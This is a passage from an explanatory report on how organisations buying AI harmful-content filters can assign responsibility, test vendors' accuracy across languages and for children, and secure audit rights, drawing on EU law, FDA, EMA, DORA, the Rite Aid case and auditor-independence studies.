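Resale adds another company to the arrangement. In May 2026 UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, released a preview of a harmful-content filter that runs on Microsoft's classifier, according to UiPath's *May 2026* (2026). A deployer that switches it on deals with UiPath, which in turn deals with Microsoft. The FDA notes that a contract facility can itself be an owner when it uses a subcontractor. Applied to filters, this would make UiPath a contract facility for the deployer and an owner in its dealings with Microsoft. A promise from Microsoft to report a fault would then help the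 deployer only if UiPath had promised to pass the report on.

### Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act

EU law will require a written agreement in some of these cases. Article 25(4) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies when an outside company supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk AI system. That company and the high-risk system's provider must specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

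Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organization that uses one in its work. The company that sells the homework helper would therefore be the provider, a school that adopts it would be the deployer, and the filter vendor would be the outside supplier.

Article 25(4) is narrower than a quality agreement because it covers what the supplier must give the provider but does not require a list of who does each task. A vendor could supply test results and technical access, as agreed, while the contract left open who checks whether the filter is running. The duty also applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes some in education, such as evaluating what students have learned. A chatbot that only answers homework questions probably falls outside the list, but grading the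 homework as well would probably bring it in.

Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components public under a free and open-source license are exempt. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A small open-source classifier that only recognizes hate speech would probably qualify, so its maker would not need an agreement with every company that downloads it. It is less clear whether a filter built by further training a general language model would qualify. A hosting firm that runs an open-source filter for paying customers is probably not exempt, because it sells a service.

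Article 25(4) does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

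The amendments also allow administrative fines for breaches of Article 25(4). But according to the Future of Life Institute, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include some schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether a new classifier from the filter vendor would count as a significant change to the chatbot's design.

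Since 2 December 2026, the same amendments have barred companies from putting on the EU market an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union names content filtering as one possible safeguard. The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market, even if it bought the filter from someone else.

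### A responsibility table for the homework chatbot

Suppose the homework company uses a hosted filter and its vendor is willing to sign a quality agreement. The agreement's central table might look like this:

| Task | Homework company (deployer) | Filter vendor | Risk if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of harm categories | Lists the harms its pupils could meet and selects categories to match | Defines each category and states what it leaves out | Some dangerous answers fit no category |
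| Threshold | Sets it for children and records the reason | Explains what each score or level means | The product keeps a default meant for general use |
| Language coverage | Finds out which languages pupils use and tests them | Gives error rates for each language it has tested | Some pupils get a weaker filter |
| Logging | Records scores, actions and filter errors | Records classifier versions and outages | Nobody can work out why an answer got through |
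| Incident notice | Reports harmful answers that the filter missed | Reports outages and defects, including those other customers find | The same fault harms more users |
| Retesting | Retests on fixed dates and after each change | Announces changes before making them | An old threshold lets more through on a new classifier |
| Release decision | Approves the rule for showing answers and can withdraw the product | Approves each classifier version before supplying it | A filter goes live without anyone judging whether it suits children |

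Choosing categories is hard because the vendor's may not cover every harm the company wants to filter. For example, an answer that tells a child which cleaners give off toxic gas may not fit any of Microsoft's four main categories. Microsoft defines violence and self-harm largely in terms of acts meant to injure or kill, and a curious child intends neither. The company may need a custom filter for accidental poisoning, or a second vendor. It can find such gaps only by comparing its own list of harms with the vendor's definitions.

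Suppose the company's users write 1,000 harmful messages in a year, 850 in English and 150 in Polish, which is not among Microsoft's eight languages. If the filter misses 10% of the English messages and 40% of the Polish ones, it lets through 85 English and 60 Polish messages, or 14.5% overall. The Polish messages are 15% of the total but 41% of those missed. A vendor's 10% miss rate for English, quoted alone, would be accurate but misleading, which is why the table lists rates by language among the things to request.

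Logging everything would mean storing what children write, including messages about their health or families. The company could instead keep the full text of flagged messages and a random 1% of the rest. With the earlier invented figures, a filter set at 0.5 flags 490 of 10,000 messages and misses 10 harmful ones. A 1% sample of the remaining 9,510 contains about 95 messages, with an average of 0.1 missed harmful messages among them. If the product handles 10,000 messages a day, the sample would include a missed one about once every ten days. Pupils, parents and teachers would probably be a better source of missed messages, so the agreement should say how the company passes their reports to the vendor and how soon the vendor must reply.

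The vendor and its customers have to notify each other of incidents. If a poison control center finds that the filter misses a common misspelling of "bleach", the homework company needs to know too, and only the vendor knows that both use the same classifier. The agreement can require the vendor to describe such a defect to every affected customer without naming the one that found it.

The last row contains two separate approvals. Under the FDA's scheme, a contract facility approves or rejects its own results before the owner decides on release. Likewise, a vendor would approve each classifier version as fit to supply, and the homework company would still have to approve that version for use with children at the threshold it had chosen.

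If the vendor will not sign an agreement, the company can still fill in the vendor's column from the published documentation. Microsoft's two overview pages cover most of the entries on categories and thresholds, but they contain no error rates by language and no promise to announce classifier changes. The company should take responsibility for each entry left empty. To detect classifier changes, for example, it could send the same test messages to the filter every week and investigate when the scores change.

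## Testing a vendor's filter before relying on it

When a vendor publishes no error rates, the deployer has to measure them. Qualification means checking that a supplier's work is fit for a particular job before relying on it. For example, a drug company can qualify a testing laboratory by sending it samples whose contents the company already knows. The homework company can qualify a filter the same way. It collects messages that people have already judged harmful or harmless, runs them through the filter at the threshold it plans to use, and counts the misses and false alarms.

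A deployer can test a hosted filter with an ordinary customer account, but an audit needs the vendor's cooperation because it examines the vendor's records, methods and premises. If testing shows that a filter misses threats in Polish, for example, an audit might reveal that nobody who reads Polish checked the training data.

Vendors often point buyers to a benchmark, a published set of test items with agreed answers. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, reported an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99 for Perspective API, its tool for scoring the toxicity of online comments. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on a set of comments that Jigsaw had published but between 0.70 and 0.83 on three other sets, so Jigsaw's figure held only for its own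 kind of text.

### Five commercial services on the same texts

Hartmann and colleagues tested five moderation services from outside, as a buyer would, in what they call an audit. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They used four sets of English texts, each half hateful and half harmless. Civil Comments has long comments and HateXplain has short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or threats. ToxiGen is partly machine-written. Because the services use different categories, the researchers picked those that best matched each set and used the highest score among them.

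The first number in each cell is the miss rate and the second is the false alarm rate, in percent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 / 8 | 20 / 44 | 25 / 13 | 52 / 7 |
| Google | 2 / 58 | 4 / 77 | 22 / 50 | 36 / 39 |
| Microsoft | 28 / 20 | 10 / 61 | 42 / 32 | 64 / 16 |
| OpenAI | 26 / 17 | 9 / 41 | 53 / 9 | unclear / 6 |
| Perspective | 21 / 3 | 21 / 42 | 55 / 22 | 75 / 1 |

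OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is unclear because the published figure, 33%, does not fit the accuracy published beside it, which implies about 54%.

No service did well on every dataset. A buyer who looked only at Civil Comments would have chosen Amazon, which missed half of the hate in ToxiGen. Google missed very little explicit hate but flagged most of the harmless texts in both explicit sets.

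Perspective missed most of the hateful statements in ToxiGen partly because of where the threshold was set. Its AUC there was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful statements above harmless ones, and a deployer could catch many of the missed statements by lowering the threshold. Google's AUC on the same set was 0.65, and no choice of threshold would make up for that.

The researchers repeated the measurements for texts about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. They published an AUC for most combinations of group and service, but only a few of the error rates. Google's false alarm rate on ToxiGen reached 99% for one group. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google labeled 385 toxic, so at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones were false alarms. Google's AUC for texts about disabled people was 0.41, worse than chance,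 while OpenAI's was 0.93. Across the board, the services flagged too many harmless texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people and were more likely to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people.

A second experiment compared about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they named. Averaged over the five services, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 for toxicity and "Being Jewish is fun" scored 0.40. The word "gay" added 0.24 to the score on average, enough to raise a harmless sentence from 0.30 past a threshold of 0.50.

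In a third experiment, the researchers estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong score. Names of groups pushed harmless texts over the threshold, and positive words such as "lucky" and "health" pulled hateful ones below it. Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. They judged 7% to 12% of the misses not to be hateful and were unsure about another 12% to 18%, so the true miss rates may be somewhat lower than the measured ones. A deployer that builds its own test should have at least two people judge each message and expect them to disagree.

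Hartmann and colleagues ask vendors to disclose whether they trained a filter on implicit as well as explicit hate, where it tends to fail, which version is running, and which thresholds suit which uses. Google's Perspective had already published more of this than its rivals, although vendors may fear that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people get around a filter. Google also warned its customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." The audit covers only hate speech in English, and OpenAI has since released a new classifier, so the audit's figures are more useful for deciding what to test than which service to buy.

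### Languages other than English

A vendor's list of supported languages is weak evidence that a filter works well in all of them. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, using short statements that native speakers had written or checked. Some statements were implicit hate, and the rest were harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. Results for three of the systems appear below, again with the miss rate before the false alarm rate, in percent. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are filters for language models, and the keyword list flags any text that contains a listed word.

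| System | English | Polish | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 61 / 53 | 85 / 14 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| Qwen3Guard (larger version) | 9 / 26 | 19 / 31 | 63 / 29 | 77 / 20 |
| PolyGuard | 1 / 61 | 3 / 64 | 16 / 69 | 40 / 57 |

PolyGuard was trained on seventeen languages, including Hindi and Arabic, yet it missed 40% of the hate in Hindi typed in Latin letters. Moving from the smallest version of Qwen3Guard to the larger one raised the average AUC in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. A deployer that upgraded because of better English results might not notice that the filter had not improved for some of its users.

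The keyword list never flagged a harmless Hindi sentence, but it also missed all the hateful ones, because its Hindi words are in Devanagari script and matched nothing. A vendor that quoted only false alarm rates could present Hindi as its best language. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of eleven filters, avoids this problem by highlighting low false alarm rates only among filters that catch at least half of the harmful items.

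PolyGuard flagged 61% of the harmless English sentences in the test, but it would flag a smaller share of ordinary messages, because Sabadin and colleagues chose sentences that are easy to mistake for hate. The filters' makers also designed them to judge requests to a language model, not to detect hate speech in particular. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds similar systems. None of this explains why the same filter did much worse in Arabic than in English.

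### Conversations with children

The homework company also needs to know how a filter handles children. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested existing filters on 2,921 short exchanges between chatbots and users aged 13 to 21. About a quarter came from real chats, and language models wrote the rest. OpenAI's service caught 4.6% of the risky exchanges, Meta's Llama Guard 3 about 8% and Perspective 23%.

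Much of this gap comes from differing definitions of risk. The researchers counted emotional dependence on a chatbot and bad advice as risks, and OpenAI's thirteen categories include neither. When OpenAI's service did flag an exchange, it was right 91% of the time. Another filter, Aegis, caught 45% of the risky exchanges under its own categories and 66% when the researchers gave it theirs. The researchers' own model caught 89%, but they built its training data and the test in the same way, which probably inflates that figure. For the homework company, it makes little difference whether a filter misclassified a message or the vendor never meant to cover that kind of message, because the pupil sees the same answer.

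A filter's definitions can also cause false alarms. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compared three filters on the same 258 conversations. OpenAI's flagged 2% of the material, Google's ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for specialized advice, such as medical or legal advice, which therapists' ordinary suggestions can easily resemble.

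Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, tested three versions of Llama Guard on 65 harmful requests that a pupil might make, and they caught about half. Most of the requests were about cheating, which matters to a homework company but hardly at all to a poison center. Even tests labeled as child safety may not fit. *CAREBench* (2026), another benchmark, notes that some things harm children but not adults, and that an earlier child-safety test took its prompts from collections built around adults. Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to look for, as drug companies learned from a contaminant that the standard tests could not detect.

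The deployer also has to test what happens after a flag. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) used a child's account linked to a parent's inbox. Conversations about physical harm produced some alerts, but those about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations produced none. Testing the classifier alone would not show whether an alert reaches the parent.

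### What the error rates mean in daily traffic

Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its filter misses 10% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The filter flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and lets 100 through. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

The same filter would look far better on a benchmark where half the messages are harmful, like the four that Hartmann's team used. Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, it would flag 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. Its error rates are the same in both cases, and only the share of harmful messages differs. A vendor's claim about how often its flags are right therefore means little to a deployer whose traffic is mostly harmless.

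Only about 8% of the flags are correct, which affects how the deployer can handle them. Having people review 10,890 flags a day at one minute each would take about 180 hours, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts. Automatically refusing every flagged message would block 9,990 harmless messages to stop 900 harmful ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false flags to 999, and nearly half of all flags would then be correct.

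### How many test messages are enough

If the homework company tests a filter on 300 harmful messages and it catches every one, the company can say with the usual 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A filter with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The company cannot conclude from this test that the miss rate is much lower than 1%, let alone zero, because a filter that misses 0.5% of harmful messages would still catch all 300 about one time in five.

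To claim with 95% confidence that a filter's miss rate is below 0.1%, the company needs to test it on about 3,000 harmful messages with no misses, because a filter with a 0.1% miss rate would catch all 3,000 only about 5% of the time. The number of messages needed, if the filter misses none, is about 3 divided by the miss rate the company wants to rule out. If the filter misses one message out of 300, the company can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6%, rather than the 1% it could claim with no misses.

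Harmful messages are hard to collect. If 0.1% of the traffic is harmful, someone would have to read about 300,000 messages to find 300 harmful ones. Reading only the messages the filter flagged would be much quicker, but would never reveal the harmful ones it missed. The company will probably have to write many of the test messages itself, with help from teachers and from pupils' past complaints.

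The messages also need to differ from one another. Kong generated the 65 harmful requests from 13 reported incidents, five from each, so they give less evidence than 65 independent examples would. Even if the 65 were independent, a result of about 50% would be uncertain by 12 percentage points either way. Three hundred rewordings of ten sentences would mostly test those ten sentences.

Comparing languages takes even larger samples. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a filter with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test items per language, the best and worst languages differed by 9 points on average, by chance alone. About 200 items per language would usually be enough to detect an error rate 10 points higher in one language than in the others, and about 800 would be enough to detect a difference of 5 points. They recommend samples of this size for each language and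 each type of error. A small company cannot test every harm and language this thoroughly, so it should focus on the most serious harms and the languages its pupils use.

A filter usually does worse against people who try to get around it than on ordinary test messages. A passing result also applies only to the version of the filter the deployer tested.

### Rite Aid and the tests it did not run

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, alleging that it had bought a facial recognition system and used it in its stores without testing it or taking other reasonable steps to protect customers (FTC, 2023). The system worked somewhat like a safety filter. It compared shoppers' faces with a database of people suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When a match scored above a threshold that Rite Aid had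 chosen with its vendors, the system sent an alert to employees' phones. Employees followed people, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy. It should have asked, because the vendor's contract included no warranty "as to the accuracy and reliability of the product" and disclaimed responsibility for misidentifying people. Rite Aid tried the system in a few stores first but did not measure how often it was wrong. By the time it switched to a second vendor, it knew or should have known about the false matches, but it again received no test results. The second vendor's alerts included a warning that a match was only "probable".

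Rite Aid did not track the system's accuracy after deploying it either. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees left about two thirds of the alerts without a recorded outcome, so the company could not calculate its false alarm rate. Even so, they recorded thousands of false matches. One person's picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. The small number of listed shoppers probably made this worse. When few shoppers in a store are on the list, even a small false alarm rate can make most alerts wrong.

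The FTC brought the case against Rite Aid, not its vendors. It quoted the vendors' disclaimers in describing how Rite Aid had failed to check accuracy, so the disclaimers did not protect Rite Aid, though they may have protected the vendors.

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether a buyer breaks the law by skipping accuracy tests. In a statement reported in Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid's 'Reckless' Use*, the company said that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and that they concerned a pilot that had ended more than three years earlier and involved a limited number of stores.

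The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. Before using any other automated system that analyzes customers' bodies or voices for security, Rite Aid must test it under conditions close to real use, and must repeat the test at least once a year. It must measure whether errors vary with characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and it may not use the system without sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate. Its contracts must also require vendors to supply the information it needs for these checks. The order binds only Rite Aid, but it shows in detail what the agency expects from a careful buyer. A small deployer that buys a filter on standard terms would have trouble getting a vendor to agree to supply that information.

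## Audit rights: what a buyer may inspect

An audit right is the power, under a contract or a law, to examine a vendor itself. An audit is needed to find out whether the vendor left its worst results out of its documentation, or how long pupils' messages stay on its servers, because testing shows only how often the filter errs on the messages a deployer thought to send. Outside a few regulated industries, a deployer has an audit right only if its contract includes one.

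### Testing, audits, certificates and inspections

A deployer can test a filter from outside, but evidence about it can also come from an audit, a certificate or an inspection. In an audit, the deployer or someone it appoints reads the vendor's records, questions its staff and may visit its offices. A certificate is a third party's statement that the vendor met a standard, so the deployer gets a conclusion and little of the evidence behind it. An inspection is an examination by a public authority with the legal power to demand access.

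The certificate a deployer is most likely to see is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, such as who can log in and how staff respond to a break-in. The Type II version covers how those controls worked over a limited period. A vendor could have a clean SOC 2 report and still sell a filter that misses 30% of harmful messages, because the report doesn't test the filter's accuracy.

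The table compares what each method is likely to reveal about four possible faults.

| Fault | Outside test | Audit | SOC 2 report | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses Polish slang | Yes, if the test includes Polish slang | Only if the vendor tested it, though the lack of a test is itself a finding | No | Only if inspectors run or demand such a test |
| The vendor published its best test result and left out the others | Raises suspicion if the deployer's own miss rate is much higher | Yes, from the full set of results | No | Yes, if inspectors can demand the results |
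| The vendor changed the classifier without retesting it | Shows that scores moved, but not why | Yes, from the release records | Possibly, if the report covers software changes | Yes, from the release records |
| The vendor keeps messages longer than it promised | No | Yes, from storage settings and logs | Possibly, if the report covers storage | Yes, from storage settings and logs |

An audit relies on the vendor's records, and the auditor usually checks only a sample of them. Suppose a vendor has 500 test reports and 10% of them are false. An auditor who repeats five of the tests has about a 41% chance of finding a false report, and one who repeats 20 has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20). If a one-day visit covers a handful of records and finds none false, that is weak evidence that the rest are accurate.

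### Audits and inspections of drug plants

Drug companies write audit rights into their quality agreements with contract manufacturers. The FDA recommends that an agreement let the drug company carry out routine audits on a schedule and for-cause audits after a specific warning, such as a run of failed batches. It also wants the company's staff to have access to the plant when appropriate, and the plant to keep its records ready for inspectors. International guidance that the FDA endorses suggests auditing a contractor before hiring it.

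A customer might conduct a routine audit of a filter once a year, and a for-cause audit after a harmful answer reaches a child. These rights don't help a customer that never uses them, like the owner in the FDA's example whose laboratory reported false passes.

The FDA can inspect a drug plant without relying on the owner's contract. It inspects before approving a drug, as part of routine surveillance, and when it has a particular reason for concern. Since 2012, US law has also treated a drug as adulterated if the plant that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in, even if the FDA has found nothing wrong with the drug itself. If the plant is foreign, the FDA can stop its drugs at the border.

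When a contract drug plant refuses an inspection, the drug's owner suffers too, because the drugs count as adulterated and the owner may not ship them. Owners therefore have a strong commercial reason to avoid contractors that might turn inspectors away. By contrast, an AI filter vendor that refuses a customer's audit can normally keep selling its filter to everyone, including that customer.

### Trial software whose vendor will not share its records

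Sponsors buy much of the software they use in clinical trials. Patients record symptoms on phones, hospitals enter results in electronic forms, and the sponsor submits the data when it applies to sell the drug. If the software loses or alters entries, the trial's results may be wrong, but the sponsor usually did not write the code. A deployer that uses a hosted filter is in much the same position.

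The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, holds the sponsor ultimately responsible for validation under its *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026). Validation means documenting that the software consistently does what it is supposed to do. EMA had found during inspections that some sponsors could not produce adequate records.

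The sponsor may rely on the vendor's records if it has assessed the vendor's checks and found them adequate. If it does all the checking itself, it still needs the vendor's requirement specifications, which state what the software should do. Otherwise the sponsor would not know about every built-in function, and one it missed could affect its data.

EU inspectors can examine outside companies that hold documents specific to a trial, but records for general-purpose software may not count as specific. The sponsor therefore has to secure access for inspectors in its contract with the vendor. If the vendor does not let inspectors or the sponsor's auditors see the specifications, its systems "shall not be used in clinical trials." This applies even if the software is widely used or has long been on the market, because serious faults could go unnoticed without outside inspection. A sponsor that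 cannot document its software also puts the trial at risk, because inspectors may recommend that EMA's medicines committee not use the affected data.

EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* describes how to examine a vendor. Qualified staff should take enough time to review the test cases for a suitable number of key requirements and write up their findings. The sponsor should make up for any shortcomings with further tests. For a filter, an examiner might start with the requirement that it catch instructions for making toxic gas. The examiner would ask for the vendor's labeled examples, the test results and the version tested, and would look for harmful answers that the vendor had labeled as harmless.

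The comparison is less exact for specifications. A vendor can list an ordinary program's functions because someone wrote its rules, but a classifier learns from examples, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do. The nearest equivalent to a specification is the instructions the vendor gave to the people who labeled the training data, read together with the classifier's complete test results.

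EMA's rule also works because it binds every sponsor, so a software company that keeps its records closed loses the whole European market for trial software. If the homework company turns down a large filter vendor, the vendor has little reason to change its terms, because it loses only one small customer.

### Banks and their technology suppliers

EU financial law gives customers and regulators more power over suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025, sets rules on technology risks, including those from outside suppliers. When a supplier supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to provide "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" (Springlex, 2022). The financial company, any auditor it appoints and its regulator hold these rights and may copy relevant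 documents on site. The supplier may not use other contracts or its own policies to obstruct them. If an audit would affect the rights of other clients, the two sides can agree on a different form of assurance.

Many banks use the same few suppliers, so the detailed rules allow banks to inspect them jointly. Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses* lets a bank send its own auditors, appoint an outside firm, or join other customers in a pooled audit or test. Pooled tests can include threat-led penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack a system the way criminals would. The bank keeps ultimate responsibility whichever method it chooses.

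Whether a safety filter falls under Article 30 depends on what it supports. A bank's chatbot that only gives branch opening hours is probably not a critical or important function, while one that takes payment instructions might be. If a bank hired a firm of human moderators instead, separate guidelines for suppliers of non-technology services would probably apply. The European Banking Authority published these on 18 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

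DORA also puts the most important suppliers under direct oversight. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, chose them. The authorities collected the registers in which financial companies must list their technology contracts, then assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. They gave the suppliers they judged critical a chance to respond. The registers show the regulator who supplies whom, which solves a problem that Cobbe and colleagues' approach to accountability faces elsewhere.

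ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) lists the 19 suppliers the authorities designated: Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, Google Cloud, IBM, InterXion, Kyndryl, LSEG Data and Risk, Microsoft, NTT DATA, Oracle, Orange, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. Each has a lead overseer that can demand information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances.

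Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the list in early December 2026. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a Paris conference on 2 December thought specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the authorities have set no timetable.

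Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell filters and are on the list, but this does not mean that anyone supervises how well their filters work. The overseers assess whether a supplier can keep its services running safely for financial companies. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, lists incident reporting, subcontracting and security among the things they examine. An overseer might look into an outage of Microsoft's filter at a bank, but would have no obvious reason to ask how many threats in Polish it misses. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, although the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

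### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that hires an auditor can replace it with a more agreeable one. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan measured the effect of this in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain industrial plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

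The researchers moved about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard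 deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Chimney readings are also more clear-cut than filter errors. The people who label test messages often disagree about which are harmful, which makes it easier for an auditor to favor the vendor. But repeating a filter test is much cheaper than revisiting a factory. If the vendor has kept the classifier version, a second auditor can run the same messages through it and compare the scores within minutes.

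A similar question arose about security reports in 2026, when an anonymous customer made accusations against Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. DeepDelver also claims that Delve's software produced a public page listing security measures before the customer had done any of the work.

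Much of the evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet of client reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusion word for word, including a sentence with a missing word.

Delve denies the claims. It says it does not issue the reports, independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, the supposedly invented evidence was standard templates, and customers can choose their own auditors. At the end of March 2026, IANS, a security research firm, still treated the claims as unproven.

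Identical wording in audit reports does not prove that the auditors skipped their own tests, because auditors often use standard language for their opinions and a shared template would explain a shared mistake. A customer who receives only the finished report cannot tell whether each auditor designed and ran its own tests. IANS advises companies to get written confirmation of this. Delve points to the auditors' role, but the auditors worked from material that customers had collected in Delve's software. IANS warns that companies that relied on a flawed report may face the legal consequences.

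### Vendors' objections

The most obvious reason for a filter vendor to resist an audit is to protect its trade secrets. A competitor that learned how a vendor built its training data could copy years of work. But a deployer can usually do without the training data and the model itself if it has the full test results, the labeling instructions, the version history and the complaint records. An independent auditor with a duty of confidentiality can read these records at the vendor's offices and tell the deployer only what went wrong. US law similarly forbids FDA staff to reveal trade secrets they learn during drug inspections.

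Other customers' privacy needs more care, since the vendor's logs may contain messages from thousands of businesses. DORA's provision for alternative assurance is useful here. The vendor could remove other customers' messages before the auditor arrives, or let the auditor run agreed searches and see only the totals.

An audit report could also help attackers, because the harmful messages a filter missed show which phrases get past it. The vendor can therefore give customers miss rates for each category and language, show the missed messages only to the auditor, and describe specific weaknesses to customers once it has fixed them. Even the rates would help attackers a little by showing which languages to try, but attackers can find that out by sending messages through an ordinary account, as Hartmann and colleagues did. Deployers need the same information to protect their users, and they need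 to know about serious weaknesses before the vendor has a fix.

Separate audits are hard to accommodate when a vendor has many customers. If each of the 18,000 organizations that used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023 sent one auditor for two days a year, the visits would take 36,000 working days, which means about 144 auditors on site every working day. A pooled audit avoids this. A $360,000 audit split among all 18,000 customers would come to $20 each. If only 100 joined, each would pay $3,600, which is a lot for a five-person company. The simplest way to include every customer is for the vendor to add the cost to its price, as long as the vendor does not also choose the auditor.

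### A minimum audit clause

A deployer could propose the following terms, adjusting the deadlines and fractions to the risks of its product.

1. On request, the vendor gives the deployer its latest miss rate and false alarm rate for each category and language within ten working days. It includes the number of test messages, the date and the classifier version, and says which languages it has not tested.
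2. The deployer may test the filter at any time with messages of its choice, including harmful ones, and may publish the results. The vendor does not treat these tests as misuse of the service.
3. Once a year, an independent auditor examines the labeling instructions, all test results including the failures, the version history, the complaints and the storage of messages. Customers may share the audit.
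4. The vendor does not choose the auditor. A customer group or another independent body draws the auditor's name at random from an approved list and pays a fixed fee from a common fund. A second auditor repeats a fifth of the tests.
5. After a serious miss, a false figure or an unexplained change in scores, the deployer may send an auditor within five working days. The vendor pays if the auditor finds that it broke the agreement.
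6. The vendor gives the deployer's regulator the same access as the deployer's auditor.
7. The vendor obtains the same rights from any other company that makes or runs the classifier for it.
8. The vendor sends every customer a summary of the findings and, within 30 days, either corrects each fault or explains why it has not.
9. The vendor keeps the relevant records for three years after the contract ends, and arranges for customers to have access to them if it closes.
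10. If the vendor refuses access, the deployer may leave at once without paying a penalty.

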